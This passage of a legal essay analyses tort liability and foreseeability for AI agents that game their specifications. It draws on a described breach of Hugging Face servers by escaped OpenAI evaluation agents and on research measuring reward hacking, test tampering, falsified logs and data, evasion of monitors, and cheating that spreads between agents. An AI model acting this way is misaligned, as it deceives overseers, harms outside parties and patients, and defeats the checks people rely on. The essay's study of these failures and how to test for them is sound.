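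Wilful blindness is therefore the more promising allegation. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined it as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. LASST can point out that OpenAI restarted the evaluations only two days after learning that agents had seized control of a server. But OpenAI tightened access before restarting, which looks more like an inadequate repair than a decision not to look. No public evidence shows that anyone at the company knew Hugging Face was a target before 20 July. The evidence so far fits carelessness better than knowledge. If the allegation fails, LASST can still argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under the Unfair Competition Law, because a business practice can be unfair without breaking another statute.

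OpenAI might also dispute whether section 1714.46 applies. The section concerns AI that allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff", and the servers belonged to Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST would therefore have to rely on the hours it diverted as the harm.

LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It seeks no damages. Because the proposed order repeats the word "knowingly", OpenAI could respond to a future escape by saying it was surprised again, although that would become less believable after each incident. OpenAI calls July's events a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these points by early December 2026. A win for LASST would not decide whether OpenAI tested its agents carefully enough, because the complaint does not depend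 on negligence.

### Harm that no one may have to answer for

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, raises the same problem in a stricter form because it requires intentional access. As Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out, no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The Act allows some victims to sue for damages, but it expressly excludes civil claims for negligent design of software. A claim that a developer carelessly trained an agent and failed to test it would come very close to that exclusion. Britain may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking.

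Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning is too broad for bodily injury, because negligence does not require intent. The hospital patient has a claim whatever the agent or its makers meant to do.

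Weil's warning is much stronger for financial loss. When a human salesman lies to a customer, the customer can sue for fraud, and the employer usually pays. Fraud requires a person who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. When an AI sales agent makes the same false statement because its training rewarded closed sales, there may be no such person, and negligence law will usually not compensate the financial loss. The customer may have a contract or consumer protection claim against the seller, but someone who was not a party to the sale may have no claim at all. Specification gaming is particularly likely to fall into this gap because, by definition, the system's makers did not intend it.

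Bills in Congress would narrow the gap. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable steps to restrict their models' hacking skills, so liability would depend on reasonable care instead of intent. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would go further and hold even careful developers liable.

### Dividing the fault

Where several parties were careless, most American states let the jury assign each a percentage of the fault. *Benavides v. Tesla*, decided by a federal jury in Miami in August 2025, shows how much this method can affect the outcome. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system reached for a dropped phone, ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Tesla had designed the system defectively and failed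 to warn of its limits.

The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so these figures could still change.

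*Benavides* did not involve specification gaming, and a distracted human was driving. The jury still held the company partly responsible for how a user would foreseeably behave. An agent that works through a queue of tasks overnight has no human operating it, so a developer would find it harder to place two-thirds of the blame on a user and would more likely blame the deployer for failing to supervise.

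In some states, a defendant may have to pay more than its percentage of the fault. Florida generally limits each defendant to its own share. California does so only for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. Any defendant at fault in a negligence case there can be required to pay all the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. Suppose the patient has $1 million of economic loss and $2 million of non-economic loss, and the jury puts 40% of the fault on the developer. In Florida, the developer would owe 40% of the $3 million total, or $1.2 million. In California, it could have to pay the full $1 million plus 40% of the $2 million, or $1.8 million, and then try to recover part of the $1 million from the hospital.

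### Allocating fault from the logs

A jury choosing between 30% and 60% has little to guide it when most of the relevant conduct happened inside an automated process. Yao proposes basing the answer on the interaction log, the timestamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and outputs. The court would examine the step that caused the harm and ask whether a human had set an overall objective, whether a chain of subgoals connects that objective to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

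Depending on the answers, the step falls into one of three types. If the human controlled each action, the AI was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the agent chose its own means to a human's objective, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent substituted an objective of its own, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for a private errand. In that case the user is not liable, and the developer faces strict product liability for a design that lacked a check on the agent's course.

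In the hospital case, closing results is connected to the objective of clearing the queue, so under this scheme the agent chose a bad means to a real objective. The hospital worker who gave the instruction should therefore not bear the loss merely for giving it, which seems right. But the log contains the hospital's instruction and not the training reward, so a court using the log alone would miss the developer's most important decision. Specification gaming will often look like a connected but unauthorised means, because the behaviour meets the literal goal. An agent that learned a different aim in training could leave the same log as one that misjudged a shortcut.

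Yao's scheme is also better at protecting users than at dividing fault among companies. In a case where an agent committed its user to paying 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship in Davos, Yao concludes that "the developer, tool provider, or deployer may bear liability", without saying in what proportions. Unlike a human contractor, an AI agent cannot pay for the harm, so Yao moves the liability to the company that built or deployed it. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the ordinary contractor rule.

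A more practical objection is that agents falsified some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face record. Yao would require tamper-evident logs and would let a court draw an adverse inference against a company whose logs are missing or self-serving, or shift the burden of proof to that company. Rule 37(e) does not let a federal court go that far when a company lost electronic records through carelessness alone. A legislature could change this by requiring developers to keep logs, so that failing to keep one would itself be a breach, whatever the agent had done.

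## Whether the harm was foreseeable

A developer with complete and accurate logs can still defend against a negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have expected its agent to behave as it did. Whether that works depends on how the court describes the risk. On 7 July 2026, when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, an engineer could have described the danger in at least three ways: the agents may cheat on hard tasks, they may leave their test environment to cheat, or they will break into Hugging Face's servers within a week to learn how their scorer works. Almost anyone in the industry would have expected cheating, and OpenAI had good reason to expect an escape, but nobody predicted a break-in at that company by that route.

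In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe it by the particular chain of events. Past cases give courts some guidance on which description to accept, but no formula.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

Much of the guidance comes from accident cases of the 1960s, in which British judges considered how much a careless person had to foresee to be liable. American courts do not have to follow those cases, but they generally apply a similar rule, under which the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact way it happens need not be.

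In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a dock where welders were working, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) (*The Wagon Mound*), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard Australian appeals, held that the operators were not liable in negligence for the fire. An earlier English decision had held a careless person liable for every direct consequence. The Privy Council asked instead whether a reasonable person should have foreseen damage of that kind. The oil had also fouled the dock's slipways, but the dock's owners could not rely on that smaller damage to recover for the fire.

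The owners of a dock lost their suit over a fire, but the owners of two ships that burned in the same fire sued the same defendant and won. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the Privy Council held on different evidence that the engineer of the defendant's ship should have recognised a small but real risk of fire. Stopping the oil leak would have cost nothing, so a reasonable person would not have ignored even a small risk. The dock's owners had been in no position to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because their own welders would then have looked careless too. Two victims of the same AI incident could likewise get different outcomes, depending on what each can prove the developer knew.

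In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent during their tea break, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The lamp fell into the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim. The House of Lords reversed them in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Lord Reid reasoned that the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably, and that burns were a foreseeable result of letting children play with it. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 law review note, the Post Office's lawyers had argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything expected of a small naked flame. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding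 was too fine.

Later that year the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (decided 1963, reported 1964). Someone accidentally knocked an asbestos lid into a cauldron of molten chemicals, and moments later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. According to e-lawresources' *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company*, nobody then knew that asbestos could react in that way. The court held that a splash was foreseeable but an explosion was not, so the claim failed. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since a splash would also have burned him. The case summary *Doughty v Turner Ltd CA 1964* records that the Privy Council doubted the decision in 2004.

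Specification gaming looks more like the paraffin lamp in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a known hazard that caused harm in an unexpected way, than the asbestos lid in *Doughty v Turner*, which was not known to be hazardous. Engineers know that trained agents exploit flaws in how they are scored, even if they cannot predict which flaw an agent will find. But foreseeability depends on what was known when the harm occurred. The lid's danger was unknown only until that accident, and a factory that had the same explosion a few years later could hardly have used the same defence.

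American lawyers often start from section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter is not liable, since handing over the gun was careless because of the risk of a shooting, not the risk that the gun would land on a foot.

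In the hospital case, skipping the test was careless because the agent might close results nobody had looked at, leaving sick people untreated. The patient's year of untreated cancer falls within that risk. If the agent had instead closed files so fast that it crashed the hospital's network and stopped a drug pump, a patient injured by the pump's failure would find it much harder to base a claim on the missing test.

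### Duty, breach and scope of liability

Foreseeability can matter at three stages of a negligence claim. In the first, a judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, and in most states considers foreseeability. The best-known example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package, fireworks inside it exploded, and a woman some distance away was hurt. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her.

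According to Abungu, Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have removed foreseeability from the duty question. Others, including New York, examine the facts of each case closely, which allows a judge to dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. California's courts consider whether the general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred. A judge there would consider the release of untested medical AI agents in general, not the specific problem of abnormal blood tests in a long queue.

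At the breach stage, the jury weighs how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was against the burden of preventing it. It does not matter if the actual injury was worse than anyone expected. Abungu borrows the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they created the same range of dangers. As the Privy Council remarked in *The Wagon Mound*, "After the event even a fool is wise," so jurors also have to set hindsight aside, which is difficult once they know about the injury.

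To decide the scope of liability, the jury considers whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", in the words of a Connecticut decision that Abungu quotes. A claim can fail at this stage because the type of injury was unexpected, the chain of events was too strange, or the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger. Courts can still find an injury foreseeable when the chain of events was strange. In one old railway case, a collision sent an engine round a circular track and into a second crash, and the court treated the passenger's injury as foreseeable.

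The agent's method matters more to whether the developer breached its duty of care than to the scope of its liability. Anyone who sells software for handling laboratory results knows that a missed result can delay treatment, whatever the cause, so the patient should have little trouble proving that this kind of harm was foreseeable. But the patient must also show that the developer should have tested specifically for specification gaming. If the developer had reason to expect only ordinary bugs, it acted carefully by testing for those.

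### How broadly to describe the risk

To decide whether a duty of care exists, Abungu would have judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury that an autonomous agent causes through misuse, malfunction or misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Abungu's main argument is that developers choose unpredictability. They use complex networks instead of more transparent models because complex networks perform better, and in reinforcement learning they set a reward and let the model find its own way to it. A company that gives up control to get a better product should not be able to use its lack of control as a defence. This reasoning suits specification gaming because the developer also chose the score that the agent exploited.

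Under the proposal, the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care and that the particular harm was outside the scope of liability, and it would not have to answer for purely financial losses. The change would matter most in states like New York. Abungu imagines an agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down a hospital's surgery list, causing the patient's death. The developer says that the mistake came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who applied a fact-specific duty test could accept that argument and end the case, whereas under Abungu's category the case would continue. Little would change in California, where judges already describe the risk broadly at this stage.

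The claim that developers chose opacity is less convincing where no transparent model could perform the task. Abungu proposes decision trees and rule-based systems as alternatives, but neither could do most of what companies now buy agents for. The developer's real choice was whether to sell the agent and how much to test it first, and courts normally examine that choice at the breach stage.

Gabriel Weil, who discussed his article on tort law and catastrophic risk in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), would have courts describe the risk in similarly broad terms when they decide the scope of liability. On Abungu's account, Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. This approach is most persuasive for harms that have never happened before. If courts required an earlier example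 of the harm, the first company to cause a new kind of disaster would escape liability, however clearly people had warned of it. In his own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil is highly confident about his account of existing law but calls his proposals for changing it much more controversial.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts need only refine the existing rules, because negligence has always required only that the category of harm be foreseeable. A developer knows that its system will make mistakes and, if the system does one kind of work, roughly what harm those mistakes will cause. For example, a diagnostic tool will misread scans and a self-driving car will have collisions. Herbosch also includes reward hacking among the known sources of error, citing a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it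 again.

This argument relies on AI systems being limited to specific tasks. Herbosch concedes that a much more general AI could make even the category of harm unpredictable, and agents have moved some way in that direction since 2025. Developers can no longer reliably predict who might get hurt from the task they set. OpenAI, for example, set its agents a hacking exercise, and they attacked a company that had no part in it.

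Other writers think some AI behaviour fails the foreseeability test altogether. Pinchas Huberman argues that harm from learning machines may not trace back to a wrongful act by any designer, manufacturer or user. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whose work Abungu discusses, argue that if nobody can forecast how a system will fail, nobody can say which tests would have been enough. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to making people responsible for unforeseeable injuries, partly because nobody can take precautions against a danger they cannot foresee.

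The category may also become too broad to exclude anything. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction together cover almost every way an agent could injure someone. If courts used that category at every stage, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Abungu answers that juries would still apply limits on breach and scope, but that works only if they use a narrower description at those stages. For specification gaming, a reasonable description would cover what the agent gains by cheating, what it can do and who could be hurt. In the hospital case, the agent earns its score by closing results and can close them unread, and patients depend on someone reading them. That description excludes many accidents without requiring anyone to have predicted the exact trick.

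### What the industry knew, and when

Much of the disagreement about AI in general matters less if the claimant can show what people already knew about this behaviour. American courts have long held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court expected them to keep up with scientific discoveries. The relevant knowledge is what was available when the developer acted, for example when it released the agent, rather than when the injury happened.

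The tendency of AI systems to game their specifications was public knowledge by 2016. OpenAI had reported on the boat race, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, listed reward hacking among five practical problems. It gave the example of a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it cannot see any mess. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, so the company would find it difficult to claim that it did not know of the problem.

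A warning closer to the hospital case came in 2018. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained to identify pneumonia in chest scans. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. These early examples showed that the problem could occur but gave a developer little idea how often it would in a commercial product.

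Rogero wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. A defendant would bring that up, but most of the measurements come from other organisations, including AI companies.

In June 2025, METR reported how often reward hacking occurred under different instructions. The rate was 80% with the original instructions and still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat." It fell only to 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and rose to 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had likely intended. These results made it unreasonable for a developer to assume that a written instruction would prevent reward hacking, though the rates do not predict how often an agent would cheat in a hospital.

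In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that when a model learned to reward hack in training, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. After that, a developer that discovered reward hacking in training had reason to worry about these behaviors as well as inflated test scores.

In 2026, researchers reported agents trying harder to get answers. Alibaba's Qwen team found that agents tried other commands when the team blocked some of their access to GitHub, a site that hosts software code. In March, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched the internet for the encoded answers. Anthropic counted two successes and sixteen failures. METR found that the same model tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.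 In June, the coding company Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved known answers.

Some of the evidence helps the defendant. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same general pattern, except for Claude models, while SpecBench showed the opposite. A high cheating rate in one model therefore does not prove that another company should have expected the same from its own. But it is a good reason for that company to measure its model's rate, especially since another benchmark showed that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

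Most of these figures came from tests, so the maker of a workplace agent could argue that ordinary work was different. That argument became much weaker in August 2026, when the research group Transluce published a study of real coding sessions. Transluce found that agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work at high rates, and it classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. An agent that marks a blood test as reviewed without opening it overstates its success in much the same way.

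### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly deploy agents in teams, where an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, published in November 2026, Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

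In the main experiments with one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a record of a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

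A developer that now deploys such teams would find it hard to defend studying its agents only one at a time. However, all the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Results also varied greatly by model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. The cheating did not always carry over to new tasks either. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. The study also came too late to show what OpenAI should have expected of its agents in July, although Vaid cites other work from 2026 in which reward hacking passed between agents.

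### What a company knew about its own models

Published research sets the minimum that every developer should foresee, but private warnings may make a danger foreseeable to a company sooner. OpenAI had several such warnings by early July 2026, when it knew that its agents had reached the internet and taken control of an internal server. It also had a public warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. On 26 June, METR reported that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set of software tasks. Sol had concealed exploits in its submissions to reveal a secret set of tests.

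A jury could conclude from these facts, and from the hacking tasks OpenAI was setting, that an attack on someone else's computers was foreseeable, even though nobody could have named the victim. Hugging Face was also an unsurprising target, because it hosts datasets and agents looking for answers had already searched the web, GitHub and copies of test material on other sites. Another developer with no such incidents of its own knew much less at the time.

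That gap narrowed on 21 July, when OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the intrusion. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating Three Real-World Incidents in Our Cybersecurity Evaluations*. From then on, any company running similar evaluations had notice that agents could cause problems outside the evaluations. For a claim against Anthropic, the publication date would matter less than the date its staff first learned of the incidents, which a claimant could find out in discovery.

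### Which risks were foreseeable, and from what date

For each risk, the table gives the date by which the evidence was strong enough that a careful developer should have foreseen it. A court could reasonably choose somewhat different dates.

| Description of the risk | Developers generally | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A trained agent may exploit its score | 2016 | 2016 |
| An agent may cheat often, even when told not to | June 2025 | June 2025 |
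| An agent may search outside the task for hidden answers | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| An agent may leave its test environment to cheat | 21 July 2026 | Between 26 May and 5 July 2026 |
| An agent may attack another organisation's computers to cheat | 21 July 2026 | Arguably 5 July 2026 |
| Cheating may spread through a team of agents | November 2026 at the latest | November 2026 at the latest |
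| Agents will break into Hugging Face by a particular route | Not foreseeable beforehand | Not foreseeable beforehand |

Hugging Face would not need to prove that the exact route of the attack was foreseeable, because the route is only the manner in which the harm happened. Against OpenAI, it could rely on the foreseeable risk of an attack on outside computers. If another company's agents had carried out the same attack on the same day, and that company had received no warnings of its own, Hugging Face would have had a much weaker case against it.

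The hospital patient can argue that the harm was foreseeable without any of the evidence about escapes. If the developer had released its agent in 2019, it could argue with some force that reward hacking was known only as a curiosity in games and research models, and that nobody had measured it in a product like its own. But by the second half of 2025, a developer that rewarded an agent for closing results should have expected it to close some of them without doing the work.

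## What tests for specification gaming can and cannot find

A developer that rewards an agent for closing results can check before release whether the agent closes them without reading them. Since 2025, researchers have published several kinds of test for such behaviour, with scores for current models. Most are cheap to run, but each catches only some forms of gaming, and a developer may find no gaming only because it ran too few trials.

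### Tasks that an honest agent cannot complete

A high score does not usually show whether the agent solved the task or cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed that doubt by setting programming tasks that no correct solution could pass. They took existing tasks, each with a written description of what the code should do and a set of automatic checks, and had an AI model alter the checks. In the "one-off" version, one check requires a wrong answer. For example, if the description implies that f(2) equals 4, the check requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the checks require both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description over the checks and to stop and report any faulty check, so an agent that passes has cheated.

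On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained puzzles, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict ones. On the conflicting software tasks, letting the agent stop and call for a human cut cheating from 54% to 9%. A developer that ran this test could have found both the cheating and a possible way to reduce it.

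*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the puzzles on Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku on 2 of 120 (1.7%). Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to tailor its code to particular tests reduced its cheating on the same 60 tasks from 22 cases to 1.

The altered tasks need checking too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting software tasks because the alteration had broken the test file. An agent can fail a broken task even if it would have gamed a working one, so including these tasks would tend to understate how often a model games its tasks.

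Handling a hospital queue is quite different from programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tests in eight settings, five of them outside programming. Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. In one setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In the setting closest to the hospital case, the agent receives a list of jobs, one of which is an empty file, and is told that the scoring program checks only for an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of a missing article. The hospital agent's developer could adapt this test by putting an unreadable result in the queue and seeing whether the agent reports it or closes it.

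Anthropic has also set impossible tasks in which the agent works through a computer's graphical interface, as hospital staff do. *Reward Hacking*, which summarises the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate as 13.3% under neutral instructions and 3.8% under instructions that discouraged cheating. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 24.0% and 31.6% respectively, so a developer cannot assume an instruction that worked on one model will work on another.

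### Planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) kept the tasks solvable and added a way to cheat. It used 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. A script placed a folder with the reference solution and the scoring tests in the agent's workspace, and monitoring software logged any access to those files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether the agent had cheated. The team ran five models with different warnings. The table shows how often each model opened the planted files.

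| Model | No warning | General warning to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a developer cannot name a loophole it does not know about. It roughly halved cheating in four models but did not reduce it in Gemini. Even the explicit ban was incomplete. One GLM-5.2 agent reasoned that its instructions forbade reading the files but not running them.

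A defendant could fairly challenge the figures for runs without a warning, because the notice in the folder described the files but did not expressly forbid opening them. An agent that looked inside had therefore not clearly broken a rule. However, the software detected only the planted loopholes, so it did not count any other cheating.

Scores on one test poorly predict scores on another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of those four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted loopholes and least often on ImpossibleBench.

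After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a planted-loophole test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It hid a second copy of the flag in surrounding systems that the agent had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on that model's safety testing, says that GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

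Another test in the same document supports that caution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

### A second, hidden grader

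A developer can also score the same work twice, using checks that the agent sees and others that it does not. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 large programming projects. The visible checks test each feature separately, and the hidden ones test the features in combination, as a real user would. For a database, the visible checks might cover joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden check asks for both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

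Δ = (visible pass rate) − (hidden pass rate)

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible checks. The gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in project size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers.

However, a gap does not prove gaming. An agent may build features that work separately but fail together because it is not skilled enough, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The difference between gaming and lack of skill matters when a claimant has to prove what went wrong, but a developer looking for dangerous behaviour before release would want to find both.

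This is probably the most useful design for the hospital agent, because the developer doesn't have to guess how the agent might cheat. The developer would take results that doctors have already classified, add them to the queue, score the agent as usual for closing them, and separately count how many abnormal ones led to an alert.

### Reviewing transcripts

Developers can also look for cheating in records they already have, without running a new test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. A company with several months of trial logs could do something similar.

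AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions in hacking exercises and mark any step outside the rules. AISI refined the monitor several times and checked it against examples staff identified by hand. Every model tested tried to cheat. The highest rate mentioned in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* is 14.1% of runs, for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed cases.

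How much a monitor misses depends on the task. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. In one case, a monitor accepted an agent's excuse that its change preserved compatibility with older software. Ghosh had better results with an AI judge, which caught all 55 cheats in one set of puzzle runs, though those cheats were all fairly obvious. Fixed rules applied to the activity record caught 27 of them.

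Asking the agent is less dependable. The models in Ghosh's experiments disclosed all 55 cheats when asked for a final report, though Sonnet and Opus had disclosed none of theirs before being asked. In AISI's exercises, models did not consistently disclose cheating even when asked.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

The tests so far look for particular acts of cheating. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to measure a more general tendency, which they call reward-seeking: a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. A grader here is whatever scores the model's work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe the procedure:

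1. Write fictional articles and textbooks stating that graders prefer one coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style.
2. Train a copy of the model on them.
3. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

The "grader gap" is the difference between the two rates. If the first copy uses the style in 90% of tasks and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points, and the model mostly follows the grader's preference. Training two copies on opposite claims helps rule out that the documents merely drew attention to one style.

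The gap tended to grow during an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In a later version from that run, the model's willingness to break a promise to a supervisor also depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. To check the method, the team measured an open model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

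A large gap would have given the hospital agent's developer reason to investigate further, but it would not have shown that the agent closes blood tests unread. A small gap would not have ruled out gaming either, because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model can reward hack out of narrow habit, without considering the grader. The method also requires training the model further, which many deployers cannot do.

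### How many runs are enough

Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose that the behaviour occurs with probability p each time someone uses the agent, and that the developer runs n independent trials. The chance that every trial is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses, the results are:

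| Trials | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 30,000 | about 95% |

If an agent games its specification about once in ten thousand uses, a developer that ran a thousand trials would probably see nothing. If customers then used the agent ten million times, it would happen about a thousand times. Most of those cases might hurt nobody, since most blood tests are normal, but some patients would probably be harmed.

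Tests find frequent misbehaviour much more easily than rare misbehaviour. In a simulated research task that Apollo ran for OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. At that rate, ten runs would reveal the problem about 99% of the time. GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate at which a test of 100 runs would miss the problem about 84% of the time. A claimant who can show that the agent misbehaved often therefore has a much stronger argument that a modest test would have found the problem.

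When a test finds nothing, statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how common the behaviour could still be. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Ghosh found no concealed failures in 36 runs of a small model, so by the same reasoning the true rate could be up to about 8%.

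The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the developer notices every case of gaming. Running the same 100 queues thirty times each produces 3,000 trials but gives little evidence about other kinds of queues. If reviewers catch only half of the cases, the bound doubles to about 6/n. A defendant that relies on a test that found no gaming should have to show how it chose the trials and how well its reviewers detected known examples.

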